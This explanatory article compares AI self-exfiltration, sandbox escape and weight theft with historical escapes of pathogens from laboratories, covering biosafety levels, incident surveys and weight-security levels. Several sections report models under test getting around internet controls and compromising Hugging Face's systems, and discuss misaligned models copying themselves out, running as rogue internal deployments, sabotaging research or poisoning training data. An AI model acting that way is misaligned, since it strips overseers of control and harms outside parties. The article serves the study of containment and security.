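# Self-exfiltration and sandbox escape in AI, compared with escapes from biological laboratories

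## What escape means for a pathogen and for an AI model

Self-exfiltration and sandbox escape are two ways an artificial intelligence (AI) system can get out of its developer's control without anyone deciding to release it. In self-exfiltration, a model copies itself to computers that its developer does not run. In a sandbox escape, a model breaks through the barrier between its test environment and the rest of the world. The nearest older parallel is the escape of a pathogen from a laboratory. Pathogens have escaped from laboratories repeatedly, and biologists have spent half a century grading experiments by danger and building barriers to match. AI developers began similar work only recently, and it is an open question how much of the biologists' thinking applies to AI.

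### Weights, agents and sandboxes

An AI model is stored as a file containing a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model's output is good enough. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on how developers should release advanced models, describes weights as the parameters that define a model's behaviour and capture what it has learned. Anyone with a copy of the file and suitable hardware can run the model. Many developers therefore keep the file on their own servers and sell access to the model, so customers can send requests and get answers without receiving the weights. Others publish the file for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight".

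A model on its own only turns input into output. It becomes an agent when a developer connects it to tools, such as a command line or a browser, and lets it work through a task in many steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as an AI that can plan, adapt as it goes and interact with its environment, for example by creating files or acting on the web, "with little to no human oversight". Containment therefore has to cover both the model's weights and the agent. The weights can be copied, though they do nothing until somebody runs them, and the agent can act on other computers while its weights stay where they are.

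A sandbox is a restricted computing environment meant to keep a program away from other systems and the internet. OpenAI described its own in a technical report on a 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Each test run had its own environment with a command line, a programming language, a browser and a way to install software, while a separate layer of controls governed the network. Some runs were meant to have no internet access, while others needed a little. Agents also often needed software packages, so OpenAI ran an internal package store to keep them from having to contact public ones. A sandbox of this sort therefore has a few controlled connections to other systems.

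Developers put models in sandboxes partly because they test dangerous skills on purpose. For a public product, the developer usually trains the model to refuse harmful requests and adds classifiers, which are separate programs that screen inputs and outputs and block some of what gets past that training. If a model refuses to attack a practice system while these safeguards are on, the tester learns very little about its skill at such attacks. That skill matters if a user later finds a way around the safeguards, or if a thief retrains a stolen copy to stop refusing. OpenAI therefore runs ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, without its production classifiers, to estimate the most that the model can do.

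When a test removes a model's safeguards, the sandbox has to contain the model at its most dangerous, with fewer other defences behind it. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) therefore concludes that a cyber evaluation should cover the environment as well as the model: which outside connections exist, what privileges the agent has, what the logs record, when the test must stop and who has to respond. The paper bases this on two incident records that it calls preliminary, and it does not estimate how often such tests go wrong. The advice hardly depends on a failure rate, though, because removing safeguards makes any remaining barrier more important.

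### The Asilomar scheme and the biosafety levels

Molecular biologists faced a comparable choice in the 1970s, when they learned to join DNA from different species and grow the result in bacteria. Nobody knew whether these "recombinant" organisms would be dangerous. In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences called for a pause in some of the work, and in February 1975 a conference at Asilomar, California, met to decide whether to end it. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues write in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* that 155 people took part, 21 of them from the news media, and that the final session voted by show of hands on a series of amended propositions. The participants disagreed about how large the risks were but agreed almost unanimously that every experiment needed adequate containment, "both physical and biological".

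*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out the principles that experimenters should make containment part of an experiment's design and that its effectiveness should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. Berg and colleagues acknowledged that these estimates would at first be intuitive, so they recommended starting with strict standards and tightening or relaxing them as evidence came in.

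Physical containment means barriers around the organism, such as cabinets, filters and air locks. Biological containment means weakening the organism so that it cannot survive or spread if it gets past them. The methods discussed at Asilomar were to use bacterial hosts too fastidious to live in nature, and vectors (the small DNA loops or viruses that carry foreign DNA into a host) unable to move on to other hosts. Berg and colleagues expected to rely mainly on the biological barriers and treated the physical ones as an additional margin, because even rigorous laboratory procedure can only reduce the chance of spread. Weaker hosts could justify lighter physical precautions, but only after investigators had rigorously tested that the weakening worked. Both kinds of barrier became stricter across four levels of containment.

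| Estimated risk | Physical and procedural containment | Hosts and vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Ordinary practice of a clinical microbiology laboratory: coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection | No special requirement |
| Low | Access for laboratory staff only; no pipetting by mouth; safety cabinets for work that throws up aerosols | Existing ones allowed; safer ones as they become available |
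| Moderate | Transfers in safety cabinets; gloves; filters on vacuum lines; air pressure below that outside | Only those with an appreciably impaired capacity to multiply outside the laboratory |
| High | Air locks; changes of clothing and showers; treatment of exhaust air and waste | Only rigorously tested ones whose growth the laboratory can confine |

Biologists chose the containment level for an experiment mainly by where the DNA came from and what it might do. Work with bacteria that already exchange genes in nature could go ahead at the minimal-risk level. Combining DNA from species that do not ordinarily exchange genes required at least the low-risk level, because it would create something new. Random fragments of DNA from warm-blooded animals, especially primates, needed the moderate-risk level and a weakened host, because they might contain hidden viruses able to infect people. Berg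 and colleagues asked scientists to postpone a few experiments for which no available containment was good enough. These included cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of an organism that could make a harmful product.

Laboratories grade their precautions by biosafety level (BSL). At BSL-1, staff work at an open bench with microbes that rarely make healthy adults ill, and rely on basic hygiene. BSL-2 adds restricted access and safety cabinets for procedures that could splash or spray. BSL-3, for agents that can cause serious disease when inhaled, adds controlled airflow and moves all open handling into cabinets. According to SafetySkills' *Biosafety Levels in the Laboratory*, BSL-4 laboratories have an airlock, their own air supply and exhaust, and either sealed cabinets or full-body suits with piped air. The trade magazine Lab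 Manager stresses that the same microbe can call for different levels depending on the procedure, the volume and the concentration. The standard American manual, CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, is advisory and likewise makes risk assessment its core principle.

### Contained hazards and public products

These schemes cover only organisms that people intend to contain. Berg and colleagues treated as a separate concern the serious problems that might later arise from large-scale use of recombinant DNA in industry, medicine and agriculture. AI harms can be divided in a similar way, by whether the developer meant to contain the system. A chatbot that gives a customer dangerous medical advice has not escaped, because its developer deliberately released it to the public. An agent that breaks into a stranger's server during a closed test, however,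 has done harm while its developer believed it was contained.

Much discussion of AI risk concerns harm from products in use. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) began a catalogue of risks from published frameworks, and the catalogue had grown to 1,725 entries by March 2026. Of the risks that could be classified by cause and timing, 62% arise after deployment and 13% before it; the rest span both or give no time. These shares reflect which risks the frameworks cover, not how often harm occurs. Slattery and colleagues warn that a heavy focus on deployed systems may hide threats from development.

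The two sorts of harm call for different defences. The maker of a product expects it to reach the public, so it can filter requests, correct faults and, if necessary, withdraw the service. People planning containment assume that the hazard will not reach the public at all. Which defence applies depends on the setting, however, and a single model can need both. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, an August 2026 newsletter from a research and advocacy group, one of the two models in the Hugging Face incident was the recently released GPT-5.6 Sol. Customers had a version with guardrails that the version in the sandbox lacked.

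An open-weight release counts as a product release because the developer chooses it, but it is as permanent as an escape. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls such releases one-directional because a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never take them back.

### Four kinds of AI escape

In AI, "escape" can refer to four different events: people take a model's weights, a model takes its own weights, a model stays where it is but its actions reach outside, or an unreleased model does harm inside the company that built it.

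People who steal a model's weights get a complete, working copy. The developer's own file stays in place, so nothing is visibly missing. Getting the stolen copy back is nearly hopeless. In an essay excerpted in *Linkpost for Jan Leike on Self-Exfiltration*, Jan Leike, who researches how to make AI follow human intent, explains that copies and backups are easy to make and that finding and securing every one is very hard. A website can take down a posted copy, which deters casual users, but anyone who has already saved the file keeps it. Weights resemble microbes in this respect, since one surviving sample is enough to produce more.

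Self-exfiltration puts the same file outside the developer's servers and is no easier to undo, but it differs in who moved the file. Leike described two ways it could happen. A misaligned model might copy itself out against its developer's wishes, or a person inside or outside the company might instruct it to. His rule of thumb for control was whether the model is running on the developer's servers. Once it runs on somebody else's, the developer may still legally own it but have no quick way to stop it, because the people who run those machines may not answer or cooperate.

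Leike expected a runaway copy to lose influence over time, since it would need a great many chips and world-class research skill to improve itself. He thought it might instead pay its computing bills through crime. His point about chips still looks strong, but the one about skill looks weaker than it did. According to the Center for AI Safety, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a July 2026 letter stating that some of those companies may be close to fully automating AI research.

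In the Hugging Face incident, by contrast, the known damage came from what the models did remotely. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how models under test got around the controls that cut them off from the internet and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. In such a case, commands and requests leave the laboratory, but the weights can stay on the developer's servers throughout. The developer can therefore end the episode by stopping the run once it notices, which took OpenAI several days. The victim still has to replace exposed passwords and repair its machines, and it cannot make copied data secret again.

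Accounts of the incident often blurred this point by describing the AI itself as loose on the internet. The essay *…but have the weights left the server?* asked OpenAI to demonstrate that no copy was running elsewhere, though its author thought that unlikely. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay objected that nothing disclosed gave any reason to suspect a breach of the weights. The commenter was right about the public record, but the question was still worth asking because an agent that can reach the internet faces one fewer obstacle to self-exfiltration.

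An agent's actions can also reach outside a sandbox without the agent having escaped it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for placing outside assessors within AI companies, compares OpenAI's case with one at Meta, where a misconfigured sandbox let an internal model reach the internet. OpenAI's agents defeated a working barrier, whereas Meta's had a gap from the start. The harm to an outsider could be the same, but the first failure calls for stronger barriers and the second for someone to check the barriers for gaps.

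The word "escape" fits least well when the harm happens inside the developer, because nothing has to leave the company. The biological counterpart is a technician who catches an infection at the bench. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) includes sabotage of a company's own AI research among such harms, and distinguishes harm from models in internal use from exfiltration, which takes the model out of the developer's hands. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, makes a similar distinction in its *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025). The report treats self-exfiltration and "persistent rogue internal deployment", in which a model keeps running on company machines outside the company's oversight, as separate pathways to catastrophe. It also lists planting hidden flaws in code and poisoning data that will train later models.

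Containment is also weaker for an AI model than for a pathogen. A model working inside a company needs access to real code and systems, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* says Anthropic has reported sandboxing only some of its internal agents. The developer holds the weights and can switch off any copy it knows about, but recalling the model's work is harder. By the time anyone becomes suspicious, code it wrote may be running in other products and data it produced may have been used to train a successor. The company would have to trace each piece before removing it.

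## How pathogens have escaped from laboratories, and how often

The record of accidents is the only basis for estimating how often the precautions set out in the biosafety levels fail. Anyone who wants to apply biologists' methods to AI needs to know that failure rate, but it is hard to find.

A laboratory-acquired infection is one that a person catches through laboratory work. In an escape, the pathogen gets past containment, whether in waste water, in a mislabelled parcel or in an infected worker who goes home. Much of the disagreement about risk is over how often a worker's infection leads to an outbreak.

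### SARS in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a coronavirus disease, infected more than 8,000 people and killed 774 in 2003, according to UN News' *Human transmission of SARS in latest cases broken, UN health agency says*. The epidemic ended that July. Over the next ten months, the virus infected staff at three laboratories.

The first was in Singapore, where a test on 8 September 2003 confirmed SARS in a 27-year-old researcher. The Singapore Ministry of Health's *The Review Panel On New SARS Case And Biosafety* (2003) reports that an 11-member expert panel concluded he had most likely caught it at the Environmental Health Institute, where he had worked. The institute mainly studied insect-borne diseases such as dengue and West Nile fever. The Singapore Government's *ENV/NEA Statement on Report of the Review Panel on New SARS Case* explains that during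 the epidemic the institute had agreed to grow live SARS virus for scientists developing diagnostic kits.

On 23 August the researcher handled a sample of West Nile virus that also contained SARS virus, according to CDC's account of the panel's findings, so extra care with samples labelled SARS would not have protected him. *SARS nearly escapes from lab via researcher*, a summary of the panel's report, adds that safety procedures varied widely among staff. The panel also had genetic evidence, since the researcher's virus was most closely related to the only strain of SARS virus the institute grew. WHO's *SARS case in Singapore linked to accidental laboratory contamination* (2003) reports no sign that he infected anyone else.

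In December 2003 a researcher at a military institute in the Taipei area caught the virus. Manheim and Lewis (2022), in *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, list the laboratory as BSL-4, the strictest grade. Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023), in *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, attribute the case to a procedural error and count 74 people as exposed. As in Singapore, the patient recovered and infected no one else, according to WHO's *Disease Outbreak News*.

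In Beijing, SARS spread beyond the laboratory's staff. A 26-year-old graduate student at the National Institute of Virology fell ill in late March 2004, and a 31-year-old colleague fell ill in mid-April. The student's mother, who had cared for her, caught the disease and died, while a 20-year-old nurse who had treated the student caught it and survived. CIDRAP News' *China confirms two more SARS cases* lists the nurse's mother and aunt as the next confirmed cases, and its *China confirms three more SARS cases* (2004) adds the nurse's father, her hospital roommate and someone who had helped care for her. That makes nine cases, five of them among people around the nurse.

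China's health ministry began reporting the cases on 22 April, and the laboratory closed the next day, according to CDC's *SARS Update* (2004). This was about four weeks after the student fell ill. Quarantine and isolation ended the outbreak by mid-May. Blacksell and colleagues count 747 people exposed and 11 cases, which is two more cases than early reports gave. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*, a 2026 review, counts four infected laboratory workers instead of the two in early reports, which would account for the extra cases.

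WHO's *China's latest SARS outbreak has been contained, but biosafety concerns remain* (2004) notes that the institute had experimented with live and inactivated virus, but that investigators had not yet established how the workers caught it. Manheim and Lewis list the laboratory as BSL-2, while the 2026 review lists it as BSL-3. A BSL-2 laboratory would be unsuitable for live SARS virus, though staff could ordinarily work there with virus they believed they had inactivated. Blacksell and colleagues again attribute the escape to procedural error.

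### Foot-and-mouth disease from Pirbright

In August 2007, foot-and-mouth disease, a viral infection of cattle, pigs and sheep, broke out on farms near Pirbright in southern England. The virus most likely escaped through ageing pipes between two laboratories on the Pirbright site, one run by a public research institute and the other by a commercial vaccine maker.

According to Manheim and Lewis, the first laboratory treated its liquid waste with citric acid, which the operators knew was not enough to make it safe. The waste therefore still required Category 4 containment, the strictest grade, until its final disinfection further along. The pipes between the two treatments were part of the containment barrier, but nobody properly inspected or maintained them. An independent review later found that they had very likely leaked.

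The second of the two waste treatments gave no protection against leaks that occurred before the waste reached it. Sharing the site also made the pipes easier to neglect, because two organisations had to agree on who would repair a common drain and who would pay. Even without human illness, the escape was very expensive, because the authorities slaughtered herds at four locations and Britain's meat exports faced restrictions for several months.

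### Influenza in 1977, smallpox in 1978 and Brucella in 2019

In 1977 an H1N1 influenza virus reappeared after an absence of about twenty years, spread around the world and infected millions of people. It was genetically almost identical to strains from around 1950. Influenza viruses mutate constantly as they circulate, so someone had most likely kept this one in a freezer.

Manheim and Lewis consider it nearly certain that people introduced the virus, but they leave open how. A laboratory may have had an accident without knowing it. Researchers testing a live vaccine may have infected volunteers with virus that was not weak enough, though scientists did not connect this possibility with the epidemic until decades later. Someone may also have released the virus deliberately. The Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, points out that influenza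 laboratories had little containment in 1977 and that scientists were testing both weakened and ordinary strains on people. He therefore rejects the episode as evidence against modern BSL-3 laboratories. That seems fair. If the source was a vaccine trial, the virus did not break through any barrier, because researchers gave it to people on purpose.

The last person to catch smallpox was Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham's medical school, who died in 1978. She worked one floor above a laboratory that handled the virus and seems never to have entered it. How the virus reached her is still uncertain.

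The largest escape in the survey by Blacksell and colleagues came from a factory in Lanzhou, China, that made vaccine against Brucella, a bacterium of livestock. In mid-2019 the factory released the bacterium into the surrounding area. The survey links 10,528 infections to the factory and attributes the escape to expired disinfectant. Brucella rarely passes between people, so the factory itself must have exposed nearly all of those infected. Even a pathogen that isn't contagious can infect thousands of people if a factory grows it in bulk and keeps releasing it.

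### What the surveys count and miss

Blacksell and colleagues searched journals, databases and online reports in English, Chinese and German for infections and escapes between 2000 and 2021. They found 309 infected laboratory workers and students, eight of whom died. Half of the infections involved *Salmonella* Typhimurium, a common food-poisoning bacterium, and 109 of them came from a single outbreak in teaching and clinical laboratories across 38 American states. Only three infections involved pathogens in the most dangerous of the four risk groups. Far fewer people handle those pathogens, and they work under stricter rules, so the low count does not mean that the pathogens are safer to work with.

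The survey's separate list of escapes has only 16 entries. Four were "internal", meaning the pathogen got past a safety cabinet or similar device but stayed inside the facility. Most of the 16 caused no known human illness. Besides Beijing and Lanzhou, the main exception was in India, where a laboratory strain of poliovirus was found in eight or ten people in the early 2000s.

Manheim and Lewis looked for events involving pathogens that could serve as weapons or that need similar safeguards, so they left out most of the everyday infections that dominate the other survey. Their list has 71 events from 1975 to 2016, including deliberate attacks. It has some errors, such as smallpox, a virus, being classed as bacterial and Singapore being placed in the United States.

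An earlier review of the medical literature had found only three of those 71 events. Many of the others became known because a campaign group, the Sunshine Project, used freedom-of-information requests to obtain universities' safety records from 2003 to 2006. Universities answered only a fraction of the requests, but the records they released included many events that were missing from official American reports on the same years.

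Fifty-five of the 71 entries on the list date from 2002 or later, but this does not show that laboratories became less safe. Manheim and Lewis think the early record is thin mainly because people did not report accidents publicly. They also note that research on possible bioterror agents grew quickly after the anthrax letters of 2001, and more research would produce more accidents even if the accident rate stayed the same. The American share of the list is also inflated, because the United States does a lot of this research and lets outsiders request the records.

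People have reasons not to report laboratory accidents. A worker who reports one may be blamed even after following every rule, a laboratory may lose its funding, and a government may be embarrassed. Some infections also go unnoticed. Routine blood tests have found antibodies in laboratory workers who never knew they had been infected, and a worker with an illness that is common in the community may never connect it with work.

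A newer review by Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, extends the period to 2024 and counts 712 infections in 250 reports, compared with 309 in 94 reports in the earlier review. The three added years are unlikely to account for all of that increase, since the total also depends heavily on where researchers look.

Compulsory reporting gives more complete data. Canada's laboratories must notify the government of incidents, and *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* (Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) counts 361 confirmed exposures from 2016 to 2022. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes nine exposure incidents that led to infection. The periods differ by a year, but the figures suggest about one infection for every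 forty exposures, so a survey that records only illness would miss nearly all exposures.

### From a count to a rate

Even with a complete count of escapes, calculating a rate would require a denominator, such as the number of laboratories multiplied by the years they operated. That figure does not exist for most of the world. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* puts the number of BSL-4 laboratories at 38 around 2010 but finds no official worldwide figure for BSL-3 laboratories, only an estimate of several thousand. The United States alone had 1,362 BSL-3 laboratories in 2008.

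American regulation of "select agents", a list of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins, provides one of the few laboratory counts that can be used to calculate an accident rate. Laboratories that hold these agents must report thefts, losses and releases. From 2004 to 2010 they submitted 639 reports of releases, 11 of which involved an infected worker. Four of those infections happened at BSL-3. An average of 292 laboratories held select agents each year, or 2,044 laboratory-years over the seven years, so the rate of BSL-3 infections was about 0.2% per laboratory-year.

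In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) treat that figure as a minimum. The four infections all happened at BSL-3, but the 2,044 laboratory-years also include BSL-2 and BSL-4 laboratories, because the government did not publish a separate total for BSL-3. Counting only BSL-3 laboratory-years would shrink the denominator and give a higher rate.

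A chance of 0.2% sounds small, but it accumulates. If a laboratory has a 99.8% chance of getting through a year without an infection, and each year is independent of the others, the chance of at least one infection in 1,000 laboratory-years is:

1 − 0.998^1000 ≈ 0.86, or about 86%

A hundred laboratories would reach 1,000 laboratory-years in a decade, with two infections on average. But this rate is based on only four cases, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05% to 0.5% per laboratory-year. Across that range, the chance of at least one infection in 1,000 laboratory-years is between about 40% and 99%.

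A laboratory infection leads to an outbreak only if the pathogen can spread between people and the worker meets others while infectious, before anyone recognises the illness and isolates the worker. If one infection in ten led to an outbreak, the 86% would fall to about 18%. None of the 11 infected American workers infected anyone else, but this is weak evidence that spread is unlikely, because 11 cases without spread are statistically compatible with a chance of spread as high as one in four. None of those 11 infections involved a virus. Of the three laboratories where workers caught SARS, one started a chain of infection.

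### The dispute over influenza research

Lipsitch and Inglesby calculated their figures for experiments like those that two groups, one of them Fouchier's at the Erasmus medical centre in Rotterdam, carried out in 2011 and 2012. The groups altered the bird influenza virus H5N1 so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people in influenza research. H5N1 had killed about 60% of the people with confirmed infections, though it rarely spread from person to person. In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or the related MERS virus more dangerous in mammals. Lipsitch and Inglesby supported keeping the pause until someone had measured the risk.

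They multiplied the 0.2% chance of an infection per laboratory-year by the chance that one infected worker would start uncontrolled spread, which was 10% to 20% in a simulation and 5% to 60% in simpler models. The result was a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic for each year that one laboratory did such work. Records from BSL-3 laboratories at a US government institute gave a higher infection rate, with three infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about one for every hundred years of full-time work.

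They assumed that a pandemic would infect 24% to 38% of the world's seven billion people and kill 1% to 60% of those infected. They estimated 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths, and then calculated 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. The figure of 2 million looks like a slip for about 20 million, because their assumptions give 17 million and only 20 million fits the minimum of 2,000 expected deaths.

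Lipsitch and Inglesby listed reasons why these numbers might be too high. Most such work took place in enhanced BSL-3 laboratories, staff could receive vaccines and antiviral drugs, and a virus that spreads between ferrets might not spread between people. The numbers might also be too low, because countries with weaker standards could take up the research.

Fouchier replied in January 2015 that an average over American laboratories had little relevance to his own. None of the reported American infections involved a virus, so he started from a rate below one in 70,000 per worker per year and lowered it for each precaution his laboratory took. Lipsitch and Inglesby disputed nearly every step of this calculation in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*.

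| Step in Fouchier's calculation | Reduction | Objection from Lipsitch and Inglesby |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed cabinets, trained staff, work in pairs | 10 times | The number is arbitrary |
| Vaccination of staff | About 3 times | The American rate already includes many vaccinated workers |
| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 times | Someone has to notice the exposure, and the drug has to work on the altered virus |
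| Less virus shed by treated staff | 100 times | Trial evidence suggests 5 to 8 times |
| Quarantine after an exposure | 100 times | No data support the number, and quarantine cannot help if nobody notices |
| Virus adapted to ferrets, not people | 2 times | The experiments were meant to show what might spread between people |

Fouchier estimated that, with ten people allowed into the laboratory, one of them would be infected less than once in a million years and would pass the infection to someone else less than once in 33 billion years.

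Fouchier's starting point, no cases in 2,044 laboratory-years, does not show that the true rate is below one case per 2,044 laboratory-years. Lipsitch and Inglesby cite the standard rule that when no cases are seen, the rate could, with 95% confidence, be as high as three divided by the amount of observation. Here that limit is about 0.15% per laboratory-year, only slightly below the 0.2% that Fouchier was disputing. The correct denominator would include only BSL-3 laboratories working on viruses, which would raise the limit further.

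The multiplication is a bigger weakness, because it is valid only if the precautions fail independently. If nobody notices an exposure, the worker gets neither the antiviral drug nor the quarantine. If a tube of live virus leaves the building because everyone thinks it is harmless, almost none of the precautions in the table apply to the people who open it. Lipsitch and Inglesby had recent examples in three incidents that became public in 2014, when CDC staff sent anthrax, Ebola and bird influenza samples out of high-containment laboratories because they mistakenly believed the samples were safe.

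In *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”* (2015), Fouchier accepted that his factor of ten needed further analysis, that vaccines did not exist for some of the bird viruses and that biosafety measures could not stop a malicious insider. But he did not accept that the CDC incidents undermined his estimate, since nobody had become infected. He also thought his critics were exaggerating the scale of the research, which he said only slightly more than a handful of laboratories had ever done.

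For ten laboratories working for ten years, Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures imply a chance of a pandemic between about 1% and 11%. Fouchier's imply at most three chances in a billion that the virus would infect even one person outside the laboratories. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *An Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific RA* (2017) later gave a figure in between, a chance of a pandemic of about 1 in 55,000 for the same laboratories and period. It used numbers from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which had assessed the risks for the US government.

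Fouchier's final number can't be a realistic estimate of the risk, because the chance that he had overlooked some way for the virus to get out was far greater than one in 33 billion. He was right, though, that a national average is a poor guide to a well-run laboratory, and nobody has recorded an outbreak from this type of experiment. Most of the width of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range comes from the guess about onward spread, so the range is more believable as a warning than as a measurement.

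### Causes and detection

Most accidents in the surveys resulted from something a person did. Blacksell and colleagues attribute 69% of infections to procedural errors and another 7% to needlestick injuries. Of their 16 escapes, ten had a procedural cause, one (Pirbright) had an engineering cause, and five had no stated cause. Procedural error is a very broad category, though. It covers poor training, the wrong protective equipment and sniffing a culture dish, and it includes breaches that investigators only suspected. An earlier review that Manheim and Lewis quote found no direct cause for most laboratory infections. Investigators may sometimes write down "human error" when they cannot find another cause.

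Failed inactivation is a more specific, recurring cause. Scientists often kill a pathogen so that colleagues can study it under lighter precautions, which are safe only if the pathogen is dead. In 2015 it emerged that US Department of Defense laboratories had shipped live anthrax after incomplete inactivation. Mislabelling can also lead laboratories to handle a dangerous pathogen with too few precautions. In 2004 and 2005 a supplier's test samples containing H2N2 influenza, the type behind the 1957 pandemic, went to more than 6,000 laboratories worldwide. Nobody caught the virus, but the recipients had no reason to take special care.

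Maintenance failures are rarer in the lists, but they can expose people who have never been near a laboratory. The deadliest happened in 1979 at a Soviet bioweapons plant in Sverdlovsk, where workers removed a filter for cleaning and, because of a misunderstanding, the plant ran without it. Anthrax escaped and killed more than a hundred people. The filter had presumably worked well until then, but the plant's safety also depended on one shift telling the next that it had been removed.

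Manheim and Lewis conclude that the vast majority of known incidents came out only in retrospect, often because someone other than the people responsible for the laboratory disclosed them. Defectors supplied much of what is known about Soviet accidents, and pressure from Congress led to the disclosure of deaths in the American bioweapons programme. In other cases the laboratory itself did not know. In 2014 staff of the US Food and Drug Administration found old vials of smallpox virus in a building they used on the National Institutes of Health campus. They found the vials only because they were moving laboratories and had to clear out a cold store.

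## Theft and leaks of model weights by people

Most people who let pathogens out of laboratories did so by mistake, whereas someone usually wants to steal or leak model weights. Protecting weights therefore means guarding something valuable against people who are trying to get it, and laboratory safeguards such as airlocks and air filters offer little guidance on how to do that.

### The LLaMA leak of 2023

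In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers. According to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, Meta approved applicants case by case and presented the release as a way of "further democratizing access" to AI research. About a week later, somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Copies spread quickly through torrents, a kind of file sharing in which downloaders also pass pieces of the file to others. Someone also asked Meta to add the torrent link to its public page for the model's code.

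Meta had already given the file to outsiders, so whoever posted the link did not need to break into Meta's servers. Once the link was posted, Meta could not get the file back, because a torrent has no central server to shut down. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, points out that how well legal takedown requests work depends partly on a model's size, because large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres. Data centre owners can switch off a leaked model if they know about it, but this would not stop a government or company with enough computers of its own.

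After a leak, the developer can no longer ensure that every copy of the model gets repaired. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a wide-ranging review of the research, notes that a company hosting a closed model can roll out a fix to every user at once, but nobody can make people with their own copies install one. Quarantine ended the Beijing SARS outbreak because the virus ran out of new people to infect. A leaked model does not need to keep spreading to survive, because a stored copy can still be used years later. The influenza virus that spread in 1977 had similarly survived in storage, probably in a freezer for about twenty years.

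The leak cannot be undone, but it seems to have done little harm, because LLaMA was not capable enough for it to matter very much. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, acknowledged that such models could produce spam, scams and propaganda, but argued that earlier open models had so far done much more good than harm. It also noted that people with bad intentions could use the leaked file freely, while a Stanford team that had built an improved version of LLaMA held back its weights until it had talked to Meta. Meta later published the weights of newer Llama models itself, so it evidently did not think the leak had been a disaster.

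RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organisation, counts one clear case of a leading model leaking irreversibly, and possibly a second. The possible second case is a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024.

### No confirmed theft from a leading developer

As of early December 2026, no leading AI developer has publicly confirmed a theft of its private model weights, and no government has confirmed one either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case up to December 2025.

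Intruders have taken things other than weights from AI companies. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the security of unreleased models, mentions that a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023. In October 2026 criminals twice breached Fireworks, a company that runs AI models for other businesses. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that they took billing records, login secrets, datasets and "other AI-related data". Fireworks did not list weights among the losses, but "other AI-related data" could include them. In one of the breaches, the attackers got in through an outside cloud provider that hosted the company's development machines.

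Criminals also obtain customers' login credentials and use models at the customers' expense, without taking the weights. Greig says the charges have exceeded $100,000 in a single day. A customer can stop this by revoking the credentials, but no one can revoke a stolen copy of the weights.

The lack of confirmed thefts is only weak evidence that none has happened. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Long-term intruders of this sort typically go undetected for years. A government that had copied a rival's best model would also have a strong reason to keep quiet, so the public record of thefts is probably even less complete than the record of laboratory accidents.

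### RAND's attackers and security levels

Most people now discuss this problem using a scale from RAND's report, *Securing AI Model Weights*. The report focuses on the weights because they contain the result of everything that went into training. It cites estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that cost and needs only the computers to run the model and some knowledge of its structure, which the stolen file may reveal.

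RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and government specialists. They listed 38 methods of stealing weights, from attacks on out-of-date software to bribery, extortion and armed break-ins. They sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and used the experts' opinions to score how feasible each method was for each class. Each of the five security levels (SL1 to SL5) describes what it would probably take to stop the corresponding class.

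| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and skilled hackers who attack at random | Access logs, multifactor login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers; tracking of every copy; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, terrorist organisations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without easily copying them; two independent layers of security |
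| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups, which can mount over 100 a year | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most of the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Storage on a completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

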